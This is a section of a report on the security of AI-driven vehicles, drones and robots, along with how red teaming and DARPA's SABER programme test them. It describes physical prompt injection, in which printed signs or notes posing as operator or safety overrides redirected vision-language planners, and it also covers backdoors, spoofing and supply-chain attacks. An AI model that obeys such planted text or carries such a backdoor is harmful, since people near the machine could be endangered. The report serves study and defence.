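
Engineers can make these attacks harder by combining cameras, lidar and radar, since a trick that works on one often doesn't work on the others. The system then has to handle conflicting readings. If it brakes whenever the sensors disagree, an attacker can stop the vehicle by fooling just one of them, but if it ignores disagreements, the extra sensors offer little protection.

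### Written text taken as a command

General-purpose AI models can read, which helps a robot understand labels and warnings but also lets anyone who can put words in front of its camera try to give it instructions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on drones and vehicles. The attacker in these tests can't touch the vehicle or break into its software, but can display a sign and try out designs on the model beforehand.

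A search program chose both the words and the appearance of each sign, testing it on several pictures of a scene so that it would work from different viewpoints. A driving program called DriveLM stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but chose to go ahead when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the wording.

The best signs changed the decision in up to 81.8% of tests with DriveLM, 72.8% with a program that chose emergency landing sites for a drone, and 95.5% with one that identified objects in drone pictures. In the most successful cases, they also worked in at least 87% of tests on a real robotic vehicle.

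In a separate simulation, a drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a sign saying it was safe to land, the drone chose that roof in 92% of runs. The model's stated reason was that this roof had "a clear indication that it is safe to land".

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, studied when models obey such text. They showed three models photographs of a table where a robot had to put fruit in a blue basket. Each photograph included one of 20 printed notes meant to change the task. The models planned the movements, but no robot carried them out.

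Notes written as if they came from an operator, a safety rule or the system itself redirected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 57–80% of trials, depending on how the researchers had worded the original command, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never did. Stating the full sorting rule in the command made the models easier to mislead. Gemini's overall redirection rate rose from 21% with the simplest command to 41% with the full rule, apparently because a note could then rewrite the rule.

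The overall rate is roughly the share of trials in which the model mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those trials in which it obeyed. For GPT-4o, that is 0.351 × 0.767, or 27%.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed after mentioning it | Overall success | Told to ignore text | Second check of the plan | Text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
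| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are older models, so the percentages may not apply to current robots. Samarakoon and colleagues also leave to later work the question of whether the defences would stop notes optimised by a search program, as the signs in *CHAI* were.

Masking all text was the most effective defence, but a robot that can't read may mix up medicines or miss a warning. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate useful text from misleading text. A robot arm using GPT-4o picked up a toy despite a handwritten warning about wet paint, and in another test it refused a harmless job because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The paper's defence, which checks whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly,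 but two cases are too few to show how reliable it is.

Requiring a password or digital signature on written instructions would work in a closed warehouse. Burbano and colleagues point out that it would fail on a public street, where a driverless car has to follow signs held by road workers it has never encountered. They conclude that the system must judge whether an instruction suits the situation. One cautious rule would be to let unverified text make a robot more careful but never less. A sign could then stop a drone from landing but couldn't make it ignore debris. Attackers could still halt robots, but that is usually less dangerous than directing them into people.

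### Satellite navigation and radio links

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing very faint radio signals. An attacker can drown out these signals with a jammer or replace them with imitations, which is called spoofing, in which case the receiver may report a false position without any sign of trouble.

Jamming and spoofing are both common in war. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam the satellite signals and control links of each other's drones, so both sides have begun controlling some drones through fibre-optic cables. Airline crews near the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East have reported false positions, wrong clock times and false warnings that the ground was close. Iran claimed that it captured a US surveillance drone in 2011 by spoofing its navigation, but the public evidence is inconclusive. In an authorised 2012 test, University of Texas researchers made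 a small helicopter drone descend by sending it false satellite signals.

Europe's Galileo system now lets receivers check that a civil signal is genuine, which makes spoofing harder but doesn't prevent jamming. Inertial navigation tracks movement from measured accelerations and needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute (½ × 0.01 × 60²) and about 1.8 kilometres after ten. Drones can correct this drift by comparing camera images with a map. Many driverless cars locate themselves by matching lidar measurements to a map, which protects them from satellite spoofing but not from attacks like *SLAMSpoof*.

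Radio links can also give an attacker access to a vehicle's controls. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a Jeep's mobile connection to cut its power from miles away while a journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Carmakers can reduce this risk by encrypting and authenticating messages, and by isolating the brakes and steering from systems that connect to the internet.

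### Training data, software supply and updates

An attacker who can alter a model or its training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. Samarakoon and colleagues cite researchers who put backdoors into robots' grasping software and triggered them with physical patterns.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If no test contains the trigger, even a million clean runs provide no evidence about what the system does when the trigger appears. Search algorithms have the same problem unless the disturbances they try happen to include the trigger. Developers therefore need to record where data and models came from and control who can change them, as well as test the finished system.

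An attacker can use software updates to reach many machines at once. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in official updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, which had valid digital signatures because the intruders had inserted the code before the company signed them. A vehicle that installs any correctly signed update would be open to the same method.

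Signatures are still essential because they stop outsiders from sending their own updates. Developers also need to protect the computers that build the software, release each version to a few vehicles first, and keep a way to restore the previous version. A gradual release works well against accidental faults but is weaker against an attacker whose code stays inactive until every vehicle has it.

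### Remote operators

Many driverless vehicles ask a human operator for help when they are unsure. An attacker could impersonate the operator, send the operator false pictures or interfere with the system that relays the operator's instructions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) lists a compromised task queue as one way to insert commands into a robot controlled by a language model. Such a command could look like a legitimate task, so telling the robot to ignore printed text would not help.

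Overloading the operators may be easier than deceiving them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered many traffic lights that were out and sent operators an unusual number of requests for confirmation. Replies were delayed, and some cars stopped in traffic. This was not an attack, but anyone able to create the same confusion across a city could cause the same backlog of requests.

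Authentication protects against impostors. The vehicle should also reject any remote command that would cause a collision, and it should be able to reach a safe place without waiting for a remote response.

### One flaw in a whole fleet

The power cut affected many cars at once because they ran the same software and met the same problem. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake on the same day.

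Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the fleet averages one a day, and the chance of ten or more in one day is about one in nine million. If a shared flaw instead makes all 1,000 cars fail together on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but the failures would overwhelm emergency services and remote operators that could easily handle independent ones.

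You cannot tell these fleets apart by their average crash rate before the bad day. The rule of three also assumes independent trials. Hundreds of millions of uneventful miles are strong evidence about ordinary driving, but if nobody attacked the shared software during those miles, they are almost no evidence about how it would respond to an attack.

The same weakness can affect more than one manufacturer's products. The Florida team found the stereo flaw in several products and algorithms. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, a note presented as an operator's override redirected the three models in 80% of trials on average. Companies that build different robots on the same AI model may unknowingly build in the same faults.

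Shared software also lets a company repair every vehicle quickly, whereas making every car different would require more testing and maintenance. It is more practical to limit how many vehicles receive an update at once and to give each one a simple fallback. The fallback needs different software and sensors from the main system, because a second copy of the same stereo software would probably misjudge the same striped object.

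Liu and colleagues reviewed 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies and found that attack research concentrates on perception and on the interfaces that turn decisions into actions. Networks, long-term memory and communication between robots have received much less attention, although attacks on them could spread from one machine to others. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers measures researchers' interest rather than how dangerous the attacks are.

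## Do current security examinations match the threats?

Judging by the published evidence, current security examinations mostly do not match the threats. Researchers usually test one attack on one component under controlled conditions, but a real attacker can target any part of the machine at any time. The US defence research agency DARPA set up its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to narrow this gap for military vehicles and drones.

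| | Most published tests | A realistic attack | SABER's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The AI model | Any part of the machine | The whole AI pipeline, counting only effects on the AI |
| Setting | Simulation or laboratory | Roads, homes, battlefields | Field exercises |
| Attacker | Knows the model well but rarely adapts to a defence | Often knows less but learns from failures | Four levels of access, with learning between experiments |
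| Methods | One at a time | Several together | Physical, AI, cyber and electronic methods combined |
| Timing | Once | At any time, including after an update | Four experiments on each system over nine months |

### What DARPA has planned

DARPA's web page for its *SABER* programme states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers have known since 2014 that they can manipulate an AI system by controlling its input, but they have mostly tested such attacks with far more control than an attacker would have in a war.

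*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) made much the same claim. Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army officer who manages the programme, had a reason to stress the gap because he was seeking proposals from bidders. He described a red team that would combine physical changes to the surroundings, attacks on AI models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare such as jamming.

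The plan has two exercises. In the first, a driverless ground vehicle must cross rough terrain to reach a goal while the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone with rotors must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission while the red team tries to make it fail. DARPA chose systems that the military could deploy within one to three years.

Bastian's formula for the red team's effectiveness is

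R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so an attack that halves the vehicle's average speed gives P = 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on standardised scales, and the three weights θ add up to 1. R is higher for attacks that do more damage, take less time to produce or cost less. DARPA wants R to be 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment of each exercise.

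A red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, and the first experiment gives P = 0.5, T = 1 and C = 1, so R = 1.2. Cutting time and cost by about 36% each would raise R by 40%, to 1.68, even if the vehicle slowed down no more than before. That would still be useful, because more people can carry out a cheap attack than an expensive one. But readers would need to see P, T and C separately to know what had changed.

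The drone version of the formula also needs correcting. Bastian's slides divide the mission failure rate by the success rate, which would make R fall as attacks became more damaging. Using the success rates with and without the attack would fix this.

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the 24-month schedule: four months of preparation, nine months on ground vehicles, nine on drones, and two for recording the lessons.

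Work began about a year after the announcement. An award notice, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), dates a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the 24 months started with the BAE contract, the first ground experiment was due around the end of June 2026, and the drone exercise will begin around March 2027.

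DARPA had published no exercise results by early December 2026. Some experiments may already have taken place without published results, because the programme's rules slow publication. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), participants in the exercises need at least a SECRET clearance, and DARPA must approve any paper before submission. So far, SABER is evidence of what DARPA thinks current testing lacks, but not of how vulnerable the vehicles and drones are.

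### The model or the whole machine

Bastian told SIGNAL Media that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". His slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere with a military AI system. They include the environment its training data comes from, the sensors, the link from the sensors to the database, the database, and the feed that supplies data to the deployed model.

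*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, supports Bastian's complaint. It compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on computer security red teaming. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the rest of the system for weaknesses or breaking into its ordinary software. The two groups had the combined skills to test a complete system, but they almost never worked together.

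The paper therefore recommends combining security and AI teams. Security teams would contribute rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do, along with experience imitating real attackers and established ways of disclosing flaws. AI teams would contribute their knowledge of how models fail. Testing each part separately is not enough, because secure parts can interact in ways that make the whole system insecure. A system can also be secure despite having an insecure part, if the right controls surround that part.

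Some researchers consider AI flaws so different from software bugs that they want separate disclosure centres and separate reward schemes for people who report them. They also worry that treating AI red teaming as a branch of computer security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly.

Their concern is reasonable for chatbots, where many of the harms have little to do with intrusion. The case for joint testing is much stronger for vehicles, where an attack on the model usually has to get past ordinary software, brakes and fallback rules before it hurts anyone. Joint exercises also don't require the two professions to share institutions. But a joint team would need safety engineers too, because AI and security specialists could miss a failure like the one in Tempe, which depended on braking limits and an inattentive operator.

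*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes the broader criticism that red teaming began as a way of questioning plans and has narrowed to searching for flaws in finished generative models. It proposes red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do.

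Questioning the design before the programmers wrote the software would have helped Uber. Someone could have asked what the system would do about a person crossing away from a crosswalk, when acting on the answer would have taken almost no work. The criticism applies less to the accident searches described earlier, such as the ACAS X stress tests, which simulated whole encounters, including the pilots' delays. Questioning plans also has a weakness, because it produces opinions, which a manager can dismiss more easily than a failure an engineer can replay.

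Testers can measure how much it matters whether they test the model alone or the whole machine by reporting success at each stage of an attack. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting separately how often attacks corrupt the robot's plan and how often they achieve the intended physical result. If a printed note changes the plan in 60 of 100 trials but causes the harm in only 15, the rest of the machine has stopped three-quarters of the corrupted plans. For printed notes, Samarakoon and colleagues report only how often the plan was corrupted.

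### From simulation to the field

Liu and colleagues' survey covers 58 attacks and 61 defences, and lists 22 of the attacks (38%) and 32 of the defences (52%) as tested only in simulation. Another four attacks and two defences have ambiguous entries, such as "simulation / physically realizable", and including them would raise the totals to 26 (45%) and 34 (56%).

Some of the other attacks were experiments on network software, and one was an offline evaluation of a model. Many of the robot tests took place in laboratories rather than in realistic surroundings.

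The figure for defences is more worrying, because engineers who rely on a defence that works only in simulation may deploy a machine they wrongly believe is protected. An attack that works only in simulation may lead them to waste effort on a danger that doesn't exist.

Laboratory conditions usually favour the attacker. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have often had complete control of the data and full access to the model. Sign attacks, for example, worked far less often on the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested than on research programs. But laboratory conditions can also hide weaknesses, because dust, glare and a poor radio link may leave a real machine with less spare information for detecting a false signal.

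Liu and colleagues recommend testing attacks and defences first in large, repeatable simulations, then with real sensors, and finally on a complete robot in operation. For dangerous trials, they recommend safety cages, soft targets, low speed and force, and an independent emergency stop.

Those precautions make the test less realistic. For instance, Sato and colleagues limited their vehicle to 5 km/h when they attacked its lidar. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a vehicle needs about 100 times the distance to brake from 50 km/h. A vehicle that recovers from a false reading at 5 km/h might therefore crash at normal speed. Testers have to estimate the difference by simulation or on a closed track.

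SABER plans to test working systems in settings like those where soldiers would use them. The ground vehicle may carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, and the red team will have to consider effects on several sensors at once.

SABER, however, covers only "discriminative" AI, which classifies what the sensors detect. It excludes the general-purpose models that control a growing number of newer robots. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers mainly those robots. Even if every SABER exercise succeeds, the results will therefore provide little direct evidence about the attacks in that survey.

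### Attackers who know less but learn more

Researchers testing a defence often know more about the model than real attackers do, but adapt their attacks less. They may have a complete copy of the model yet test a new defence only with attacks that existed before it. A criminal without a copy can still watch an attack fail and try something else.

Security tests can report a much lower attack success rate than an attacker would achieve. Suppose a defence always blocks nine of ten known attacks and never blocks the tenth. A tester who tries each attack ten times will report a success rate of 10%. An attacker who tries them in turn until one works, then repeats it, will fail at most nine times in 100 attempts, a success rate of at least 91%.

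SABER addresses both knowledge and learning. DARPA plans to give the red team four levels of access, from "white-box", where testers can examine the model's inner workings, to "hidden-box", the most restricted. Comparing the results should show how much an attack depends on inside information. The exercises will also include attacks that are easier or harder to notice.

Each exercise has experiments after one, three, six and nine months, so the red team can use what it learns from each to prepare for the next. The defenders have less chance to adapt, because although DARPA will share the findings with them, making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. The exercises should therefore show how quickly an attacker improves against a system that largely stays the same, but are unlikely to show whether a repaired system would resist attack.

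### Several attacks at once

Bastian claimed in March 2025 that no earlier work had combined physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks in the way an operational red team needs. DARPA quotes him as saying that researchers had not fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things to cause real harm".

The planned drone exercise shows why it matters to test attacks in combination. Militaries are adding AI to drones so that the drones can finish a mission after jamming cuts off the human operator. If testers only jam the link, the AI takes over and the drone may pass. If they only show the drone a misleading object, the operator may notice the mistake and correct it, and the drone may pass again. An attacker who does both first jams the link to cut off the operator, then deceives the AI that has taken over.

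Testers can't try every combination. The eight points of interference on Bastian's diagram can be combined in 247 ways, before counting the many possible attacks at each point. DARPA expects each experiment to last at least seven days, which gives a minimum of 28 days for each system. Even at five combinations a day, a red team would test only 140 in that time.

Most defences also guard only part of the system. Liu and colleagues found that 46 of the 61 defences protect the stage where decisions become actions, while only two protect networks and outside services. A check just before the system acts can stop a dangerous movement whatever caused it, but it may rely on information that the attacker has already corrupted. If the planner and the safety check both use a map that wrongly shows a corridor as empty, the check will approve a path through it even when a person is in the way.

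A sequence of steps can also be dangerous even when each step looks reasonable. For example, a camera correctly reads a sign, the planner follows its text as an instruction, and the controller carries out a permitted movement. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling each piece of information with its source and level of authority, so that later components can distinguish a sign's instruction from the owner's. A red team could then test whether those labels stay attached from the camera to the motors.

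### Once or continuously

A security examination shows how one version of a system behaves in the conditions that testers tried. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, because users and threats keep changing, and that developers need to keep monitoring and evaluating their systems afterwards.

Monitoring cannot replace repeated red-team attacks, however, because it shows engineers what has already happened to the machine, while red teamers can provoke a failure before an enemy does. A hidden backdoor, for example, might leave no trace in years of monitoring until somebody used it.

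DARPA describes SABER's exercises as "more than just one-off verifications", and four experiments on each system are a clear improvement on one. But the experiments end after nine months, so they still fall short of continuous testing. DARPA hopes that the programme's methods and software will let the military continue the work, but that will depend on money and staff that the 24-month plan doesn't provide.

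The timing of the ground exercise may already be a problem. In the questions and answers for bidders, one bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road driving, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA declared RACER ready to pass to military units and commercial users on 14 January 2026. The BAE contract is dated 18 days later. If SABER uses RACER, its red team will examine a system that other organisations can already adopt, and any serious flaw will be harder to correct than during development.

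### Flaws that nobody knows how to patch

Repeated testing is most useful when engineers can fix what it finds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* warns that they often can't with AI. Programmers can fix many ordinary security bugs with a small change to the code. By contrast, after more than a decade of work, researchers have made little progress towards making image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give the wrong answer.

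A flaw in an image classifier is harder to fix than a missing password check, which a programmer can simply add. The classifier's behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers, and no single one of them is the mistake. Engineers can train the classifier on the stickers that made it misclassify images, but an attacker can then look for different stickers.

Computer security also has a few flaws like this. The paper's example is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that has no general fix. The industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes the others harder to carry out, and adds layers of protection. The paper recommends doing the same for AI and recording each unpatchable weakness as a class, with individual attacks listed under it. Developers would then be less likely to assume that blocking one sticker attack solves the problem.

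If everyone already knows that stickers can fool a car's classifier, a red team adds little by showing it again. It is more useful to find out how much the attack costs, how often it works on a moving car, and whether the map, the other sensors and the brakes prevent a crash anyway.

Some flaws in AI systems can be patched. The Florida team, for example, fixed the cause of the striped-pattern error in older stereo software. Developers should have to show that a flaw is unpatchable before they rely on other layers to contain it, since they could easily use the label as an excuse for not fixing it.

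### Would a real attacker bother?

Many laboratory attacks require a skilled team, a copy of the model and weeks of computing. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, questions whether attackers outside the laboratory use such methods. Gradients are the calculations that researchers use to find a small change that will fool a model. Protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis simply by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

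Considerable evidence supports this view. Carefully designed stickers mostly failed against commercial cars, while armies jam drones every day with much simpler methods. Even *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, which argues for more red teaming, acknowledges that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A developer with a limited budget should usually secure the radio link and the update server before defending against stickers.

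But the argument gives little reason to think the system as a whole is safe. If attackers choose the easiest route, a laboratory attack may exaggerate the danger of one difficult route while the easier ones go untested. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* starts from the same premise, that attackers exploit the weakest link, and concludes that red teams should test more of the system.

The easiest way to attack a system also changes over time. Jamming has made it worthwhile to build drones that can finish a mission without a radio link, which makes their AI a more attractive target. An attack that is hard to discover can be easy to copy. The Florida researchers needed expert knowledge to work out why stereo cameras misjudge repeated patterns, but an attacker who has read about it may need only a projector and a picture of a checkerboard.

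SABER will provide some of the missing evidence, because its formula includes the time and cost of each attack. However, DARPA counts cyber and electronic attacks only when they affect the AI, so the programme excludes the most useful comparison, which is with ordinary jamming that simply disables the drone. For example, the results could show that deceiving the AI costs $10,000, but not whether a $500 jammer would also have stopped the drone.

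Sceptics are probably right about most vandals and petty criminals, who have little reason to study a car's perception software. The sceptics' argument is much weaker for armies and intelligence agencies, which have experts, money and time to prepare.

### Can automated red teaming close the gap?

Automated tools differ in how much they can discover, and the simplest replay a stored collection of attacks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes continuous automated red teaming, a computer security practice in which software checks an organisation's defences in real time rather than in occasional exercises. A robot maker could use such a tool to run thousands of known attacks against every new software version. This would catch old weaknesses that return, but a perfect score would be little evidence that the robot could resist an attack missing from the collection.

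Search tools can find attacks that nobody has written down, much as adaptive stress testing found the coordination flaw in ACAS X. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for wording that makes a robot controlled by a language model act unsafely. These tools can also adapt to a defence, as a persistent attacker would. But people still decide what the tools can vary. For example, RedVLA can find a surprising place to put a knife, but it can't discover that jamming the robot's network makes the knife more dangerous.

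General-purpose AI models may loosen this limit because they can read a system's code and documents and propose their own lines of attack. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. This is strong evidence that, at least in software, automated tools do more than repeat old attacks faster. Vehicles and robots contain much ordinary software, so their developers should benefit if they find and fix the flaws before attackers find them with similar models.

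Automation helps much less with field testing. A program can try a million patterns overnight on a simulated camera, but someone still has to print the best ones, put them beside a road and drive past them in sun and rain. If the simulator handles glare badly, the program may also select patterns that work only because of that error.

Automated search can at least help testers choose which attacks to try in the field. SABER aims to produce a software agent that takes information about a system, recommends attack methods, and uses field results to improve later recommendations. This is a sensible approach when testers have 28 days and hundreds of possible combinations.

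One risk is that an agent that learns from past successes will tend to recommend similar attacks, and its record will look better the longer it avoids unfamiliar ones. A red team could reduce this risk by reserving some of its field time for attacks that the agent ranks low or has never seen, just as the tree search used on ACAS X favours neglected branches.

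## How does a finding become a prevented failure?

A finding prevents a failure only if engineers change the system or its operators change how they use it. *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries*, a guide from the risk-management company DNV, covers this work in a single step of recording the results, sharing them and planning how to fix the weaknesses. Engineers have to reproduce the failure, judge how much it matters, find its cause, look for related cases, choose a remedy, test it, correct the safety case and monitor the system once it is back in service. A finding can get lost at any of these points.

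### From a report to a cause

In an invented example, a delivery drone measures distance with a stereo camera whose lenses are 12 cm apart. A red team flies it in simulation towards a wall with vertical black and white stripes that repeat every 4 cm. In 12 of 200 runs, the camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 50%.

The engineers first have to reproduce the failure. It occurs in 6% of runs, so someone who repeats the flight ten times has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss the report as a mistake. A 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once requires 49 runs. Replaying one of the 12 failed runs is much quicker, but is possible only if the red team saved the software version, the camera images and the simulator's random seeds.

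Next they rate severity and exposure. The drone flies at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. It starts braking when the wall appears to be 12 metres away. If the wall is really 8 metres away, the drone hits it at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8), or about 4.5 m/s (10 mph), and could fall on someone below. The company's drones fly towards walls with troublesome stripes about 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. If all those walls caused errors as often as the red team's, the fleet would make about 440 such errors a year.

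Teams often misjudge exposure by treating the red team's 6% as an accident rate or by dismissing a failure because its conditions look rare. Past routes are also a poor guide to exposure if someone could create those conditions, for example by hanging a striped banner beside a landing site.

A plausible explanation for a failure still needs to be tested. Suppose all 12 failures happened in bright simulated sunlight. An engineer might blame glare, adjust the exposure and see fewer failures without having fixed the real fault. A better test is to keep the sunlight and remove the stripes, then put the stripes back and change their spacing.

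If the software is matching the wrong stripe, the size of the error should follow from the geometry. With lenses a distance B apart and stripes that repeat every w, a mismatch of one stripe can make a wall at distance Z appear to be at

Z × B / (B − w)

For 4 cm stripes, that is 12/8, or 1.5 times the true distance, which matches the finding. For 8 cm stripes, it is 12/4, or three times the true distance. If the testers switch to 8 cm stripes and the error triples the distance, that is very good evidence that they have found the cause.

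The formula also helps find related cases. As the stripe spacing approaches 12 cm from below, the wall appears farther away. With 8 cm stripes, the drone would start braking only 4 metres from the wall and hit it at 7.7 m/s (17 mph), so the red team's wall was not the most dangerous one. Stripes wider than 12 cm should only make the wall seem too close, which stops the drone needlessly. Fences, shutters and metal grilles are also worth testing. A team that records the finding as "fails at this wall" will probably fix only that case.

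### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks remedies by how much of the danger they remove, starting with the cause itself.

| Remedy | What it removes | For the drone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | The cause | Matching software that recognises repeated patterns | Takes time and can introduce new faults |
| Withdrawal from service | All exposure, while it lasts | Grounding the fleet | Ends the service but leaves the flaw in place |
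| Narrower operational design domain | Exposure to known conditions | Routes that avoid striped walls | Relies on a complete, current list |
| Retraining | Some of the failures | Training on pictures of striped walls | Can leave similar cases unfixed |
| Runtime monitor | Some of the harm after a failure | A radar that applies the brakes | Misses some failures and stops some safe flights |
| Human procedure | Some of the harm, if a person acts in time | A remote operator who watches each approach | People get distracted and react slowly |

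The US military's system safety standard has a similar order of preference: eliminating the hazard through design, reducing the risk through design, adding safety devices, adding warnings, and finally using procedures and training.

Teams usually need the quick remedies before the strong ones. The drone company could ground its fleet within minutes and reroute it within days, but new matching software might take months. The company may then treat the temporary measure as a permanent fix. Once the drones are flying again on other routes, managers have less reason to pay for a redesign, and the route restriction may lapse when a customer moves in next to a striped wall.

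Narrowing a system's operating domain works only if the system can tell when it is leaving that domain. A system that relies on a map of striped walls to do this will miss one painted yesterday. Systems can also fail inside their domain, as the Tempe crash showed.

Retraining may fix only the case that failed, but it appeals to engineers because they can do it without fully understanding the fault. They add pictures of the striped wall with the correct distances, train the model again and repeat the failed test. Because training rewards correct answers on the pictures supplied, the model may learn to recognise that wall without learning to handle repeated patterns. In the example, a retrained model might fail in none of 200 runs with 4 cm stripes and still fail in nine of 200 with 8 cm stripes.

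Engineers can check for this by keeping some stripe spacings and surfaces out of the training pictures, then testing the model on them. They also need to repeat older tests, because retraining changes many of the model's learned numbers at once and can make it worse at something it used to do well.

A runtime monitor is meant to catch the result of a fault without changing the faulty component. SimpleVLA-Guard, the robot monitor described earlier, let through about a third of the unsafe acts in simulated tests on familiar tasks. For the drone, a radar would be a better monitor than a second stereo camera.

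Human procedures are weakest when events move fast. From 12 metres away, the drone can fly only 2 more metres, which takes 0.2 seconds, before it must brake. No remote operator could notice the error and respond in that time. A procedure could still help earlier, for instance if staff inspected new delivery sites for striped surfaces.

When nobody knows how to remove the cause, as with stickers that fool image classifiers, a team has to combine several of the weaker remedies and say openly that the flaw remains.

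### What the drone must pass before full service

Suppose the company redesigns the matching software and adds a radar that brakes whenever something is within 12 metres. The red team repeats its test, and the camera now misjudges the wall in 0 of 200 runs. If the failure rate were still 6%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 240,000, so the repair clearly worked on that wall.

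The fix may not have worked well enough. By the rule of three, 200 runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 1.5%, which would mean about 110 errors over 7,300 approaches a year.

The company therefore needs a target. Say it accepts an average of at most one collision with a striped wall per year, or one in 7,300 approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the complete drone meets this target, it would need 21,900 runs without a collision.

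Testing the camera and the radar separately reduces the number. If the camera misjudges at most one wall in 730, and the radar fails to stop the drone in at most one in ten of those cases, the target is met. The team would need:

- **2,190 clean camera runs**, with stripes, angles and lighting in the proportions the fleet encounters.
- **30 clean radar runs**, in which testers deliberately feed the drone a false camera distance and check that the radar stops it.

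That takes about a tenth of the testing but gives less certainty. Each result has up to a 5% chance of misleading the team, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 10%. The radar runs also have to include conditions that might affect both sensors, such as heavy rain, because a result from dry weather will be too optimistic if the radar tends to fail when the camera does.

These runs estimate a failure rate, but the team should also search for the worst case. A sample of striped walls in their usual proportions might include very few with 11 cm spacing, where the error is greatest. A search algorithm can vary the spacing, angle and light to look for the largest error. If it finds a failure, the engineers go back to looking for a cause, even if the overall rate is within the target.

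The repair may also have caused new problems. Software that rejects repeated patterns could reject ordinary brickwork and leave the drone unable to judge its distance from a house. Differential stress testing, described earlier, can find such problems because it looks for cases that the old version handled and the new one fails. Testers then fly the real drone towards padded walls to check whether the simulated camera makes the same errors as the real one. If any of these tests leads to another change in the matching software, the count of clean camera runs goes back to zero.

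Before the drone returns to service, the team has to correct its safety case. The old version presumably claimed that the camera could measure the distance to any wall. The team should replace that claim with one that the evidence supports, not just attach the new test results. It should then check every other claim that relies on the camera, such as the claim that the drone can land between parked cars.

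A gradual return limits the damage if the team has missed something, but it produces evidence slowly. At a tenth of its normal deliveries, the fleet would encounter about 60 striped walls a month, so a month without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 5%. Engineers can learn more by recording every disagreement between the camera and the radar. At the permitted rates, there would be about ten disagreements a year for each collision, so they could spot a rising trend before a drone hits anything.

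### How ACAS X changed during development

The best-documented real case is ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system whose stress tests were described earlier. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

ACAS X replaced most of the rules with a table of numbers. Designers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for issuing an instruction, strengthening it or reversing it. A computer calculates the best choice for each situation. To act on a finding, designers can adjust the penalties and recalculate the table. This is simpler than rewriting rules, but one adjustment can alter the system's behaviour in many situations, so they have to repeat the simulations.

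The team spent 15 months repeatedly measuring performance and changing the logic, by hand or by automatic optimisation. Repeating full simulations after each change took a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues describe surrogate modelling, which needs less computation because it uses a quick approximation to predict how a change will perform.

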